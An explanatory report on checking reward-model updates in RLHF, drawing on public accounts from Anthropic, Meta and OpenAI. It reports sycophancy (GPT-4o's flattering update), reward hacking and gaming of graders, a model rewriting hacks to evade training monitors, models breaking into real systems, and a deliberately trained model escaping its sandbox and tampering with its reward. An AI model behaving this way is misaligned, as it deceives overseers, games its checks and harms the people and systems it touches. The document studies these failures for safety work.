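The number of careful labels an audit needs rises quickly when the bias is small or there are many possible biases. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 57% preference for flattery from an even split, at the 5% significance level, a team needs about 400 careful labels. Auditing 30 possible biases with 40 pairs each takes 1,200. The Bayesian check can use the labels the team already has to find the reward gaps that moved most surprisingly. If it flags three of the 30, auditing those takes 120 careful labels.

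The team should still use part of its audit to check a random sample of the policy's outputs, because the conflict check can't find errors that both sources share. A small sample can't rule out such errors, though. Afrin and Shihab used outside measures of quality to bound how much an ensemble's score could overstate quality after a search. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the bound was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

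## Evidence from deployed systems

By 2022, developers were retraining reward models on their policies' outputs about once a week, and some have published how they mixed old and new labels. No developer appears to have run a formal conflict check on a new batch of labels before using it, but the public accounts show what teams looked at instead and why they stopped retraining.

### Weekly updates in 2022 and 2023

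*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Anthropic's past online training. Crowdworkers first made 44,000 comparisons of how helpful an early model's responses were. They made another 52,000 comparisons of responses that a reward model had picked, usually from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 comparisons were of responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. In each round, it retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons together to add data on high-scoring responses, which had been sparse. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

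An average week of this last phase produced about 4,400 comparisons, less than 4% of the final pool, so one bad batch can do only limited damage to judgements that the old data cover well. But the small share gives little protection on kinds of response that only the optimised policy produces, because the new labels are almost the only evidence about them.

The labellers would have made a conflict check on these data less reliable. Anthropic did not keep the pool of crowdworkers fixed, and thought their quality had probably improved during the project, so an alarm could have meant that the later labels were better. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. If labellers' weights on flattery vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 20 labellers has a standard deviation of 0.11, however many comparisons each of them makes. This caps the precision (the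 inverse of the variance) at 80. A check that treated thousands of comparisons as independent would greatly overstate its precision and raise false alarms.

Falling accuracy would also have been a misleading warning sign. The final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, predicted 74% of choices correctly on the first kind, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The researchers attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart. The Bayesian check allows for this because the model already predicts a nearly even split when the reward gap is small.

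Crowdworkers also saw less improvement between versions of the policy than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the policies themselves. Unless a team compares predictions and labels on the same conversations, it may mistake a change of prompts for a conflict.

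Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2, a family of openly released language models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy and collected comparisons on the latest one before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

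Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The first used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data sampled from its safety comparisons and open-source data. The second used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and the helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Meta started with open-source comparisons because it had few of its own, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. These comparisons serve as a fixed reference that Meta's policy model could not influence, but about three quarters of the ones Meta lists concern online forum posts rather than chatbot responses.

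Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test its reward models. The helpfulness model averaged 63% accuracy on its own test data, and at that level 1,000 comparisons measure accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Meta could therefore have done a first check for a large conflict, with little compute, by scoring each new batch with the previous reward model before retraining.

A full check would have taken more work, because Meta's training loss does not correspond to a probability model. When annotators marked a strong preference, the loss subtracted a margin from the reward gap. With equal scores and a margin of 1, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54% instead of 100%. An analyst can't simulate labels from these probabilities, and would have to refit the reward model without the margin or model the strength of preference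 explicitly.

### Reward models built from user behaviour

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "love" reaction on a chatbot's message. The researchers trained policies with different weights on this prediction and compared three versions in live use, each on at least a million prompts. More weight led to more love reactions, which matched the direction of the offline predictions. However, when the researchers read the responses, they found that the most heavily optimised version had also started ending conversations unnecessarily. The reward model did predict love reactions, so a check of those predictions alone would not have caught this problem.

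*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots for social conversation, describes the closest deployed precedent for a conflict check. After a public launch in July 2024, Meta developed eight more versions and tracked their performance with two reward models, one trained on internal traffic and one on user traffic. It also ran A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly assigned users. At version 12, the win rate measured by the user-traffic model rose above 70%, diverging sharply from the other model's, while engagement in the A/B test fell. The researchers took the divergence as a warning that the policy had overfitted to the traffic used to train the user-traffic model.

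Like the Bayesian check, this method compares two sources of evidence about the same policy, but it has no reference distribution for judging how much divergence is surprising. The two scores alone also couldn't show which reward model was faulty, but Meta had engagement figures to help identify it. Engagement is a doubtful proxy for what people want, but here it at least moved in the opposite direction to the suspect reward.

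### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no contrary signal from its users when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the update included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the primary reward signal. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model.

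Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It released the model because of positive signals from users, a decision it later said was wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version.

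The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that supplied the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, a policy trained on their ratings should also get good ratings in the tests.

The case only partly matches the problem of updating a reward model, because OpenAI added a reward signal to others and does not say that it retrained an existing reward model. A policy can change greatly while every reward model stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the ratings signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the first combination cuts the odds of flattery to about 2% of their original level, and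 the second multiplies them by about 7. T is zero because neither reward model has changed.

### What a check on the ratings would have needed

OpenAI could still have used a conflict check to decide whether to give the ratings any weight. It would have fitted a reward model to the preference data behind the primary signal, updated the model on the ratings, and compared the reward gaps between agreeable and candid replies to the same message before and after the update. Ratings of single responses are hard to use for this, but OpenAI's A/B tests also collect side-by-side preferences, which would have suited the Bradley–Terry formula better and covered the new policy's own outputs.

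| What the check needs | What OpenAI's account gives |
| --- | --- |
| The original preference data, including how many comparisons bear on flattery | A primary signal restrained sycophancy; nothing on the data behind it |
| The ratings, with the responses and conversations they concern | The ratings came from ChatGPT; no counts or examples |
| A model of which users rate, and when | Nothing |
| A prior for the ratings' bias, set before the check | A statement after the event that user feedback can favour agreeable responses |

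Because of those gaps, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the check would have raised an alarm. As in the earlier flattery example, that depends on how many of the original comparisons bear on flattery and how much bias the team expected beforehand. The primary signal may not have come from a single reward model trained on comparisons, since OpenAI says only that its rewards come from a variety of sources. If the harm came from several changes acting together, a check on the ratings alone could have missed it.

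Before the release, OpenAI could see one conflict, between its testers' impressions and its metrics. It had no rule for resolving the conflict and went with the metrics. A tail probability would have quantified the conflict, but someone would still have had to decide which source to trust. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback before a release.

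### Monitoring and rollbacks in 2026

Human preferences still play a part in training the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of partners that April, lists choosing between responses as one of the tasks given to crowd workers. But the 2026 disclosures cover monitoring a policy's behaviour in much more detail than updating its reward model.

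OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors came close to testing reward gaps directly. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with the creature words higher. OpenAI had already linked the mentions to that personality through usage data. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

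These comparisons resemble the reference pairs proposed earlier, but OpenAI knew which words to look for, and nobody would have written pairs about goblins in advance. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when it did not seem alarming, and found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. A team that chooses reference pairs before training needs a way to add new ones as odd habits appear.

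Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task as intended). The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and changed the training environments (tasks paired with automatic rewards) so that the model would not learn it again.

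Anthropic intervened because of behaviour it saw during training, and it does not mention a conflict between old and new preference data. It repaired the source of the rewards and also went back to an earlier policy. This agrees with the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, in which a better reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised.

A larger stop followed in April, when Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

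Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that its training monitors caught about 90% of the known reward hacks in a test set often enough to rate each as a severe issue. The hacks they did not reliably catch included a wrong answer stated so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. This failure matters most for later labels because the error is in the grader's judgement. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at rewriting hacks to escape notice, none fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did.

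Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against these monitors. It keeps the monitors as a held-out test, develops fixes against a separate evaluation, and trains on a third set of data. A conflict check needs the same separation. If a team trains its reward model on the reference pairs, the reward gaps for those pairs may stay the same while the model starts to misjudge similar pairs outside the set.

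Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Automatic filters can also discard correct flags. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that a second round of filtering in its monitoring of internal use cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the true positives.

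According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning model activity, and pause the activity automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. This rule applies to model activity rather than reward data, but it settles in advance what happens when teams can't resolve an alert. There was no such rule for responding to the GPT-4o testers' unease.

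### From a rollback to a cause

These accounts are good evidence of what a developer noticed, when it stopped and what it changed. But they are selective, since developers choose which failures to publish and rarely say how many similar updates went well, and they are even weaker evidence of what caused the failures.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Within weeks, it revised this explanation after further analysis, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic then searched its training data for the origin of the bias and found no single root cause.

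Anthropic got firmer evidence from a controlled experiment. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. Anthropic can therefore say that heavy reward hacking in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents.

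A rollback can't isolate which change caused a problem, because it reverses every change in an update at once. GPT-4o's flattery receded when OpenAI restored the old version, so the fault lay somewhere in the update. Separating the effects of user ratings, memory and fresher data would take eight training runs, one for each combination of the three. Removing one change at a time would take fewer runs, but if any two changes were enough to cause the problem, each would wrongly appear harmless. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports neither experiment.
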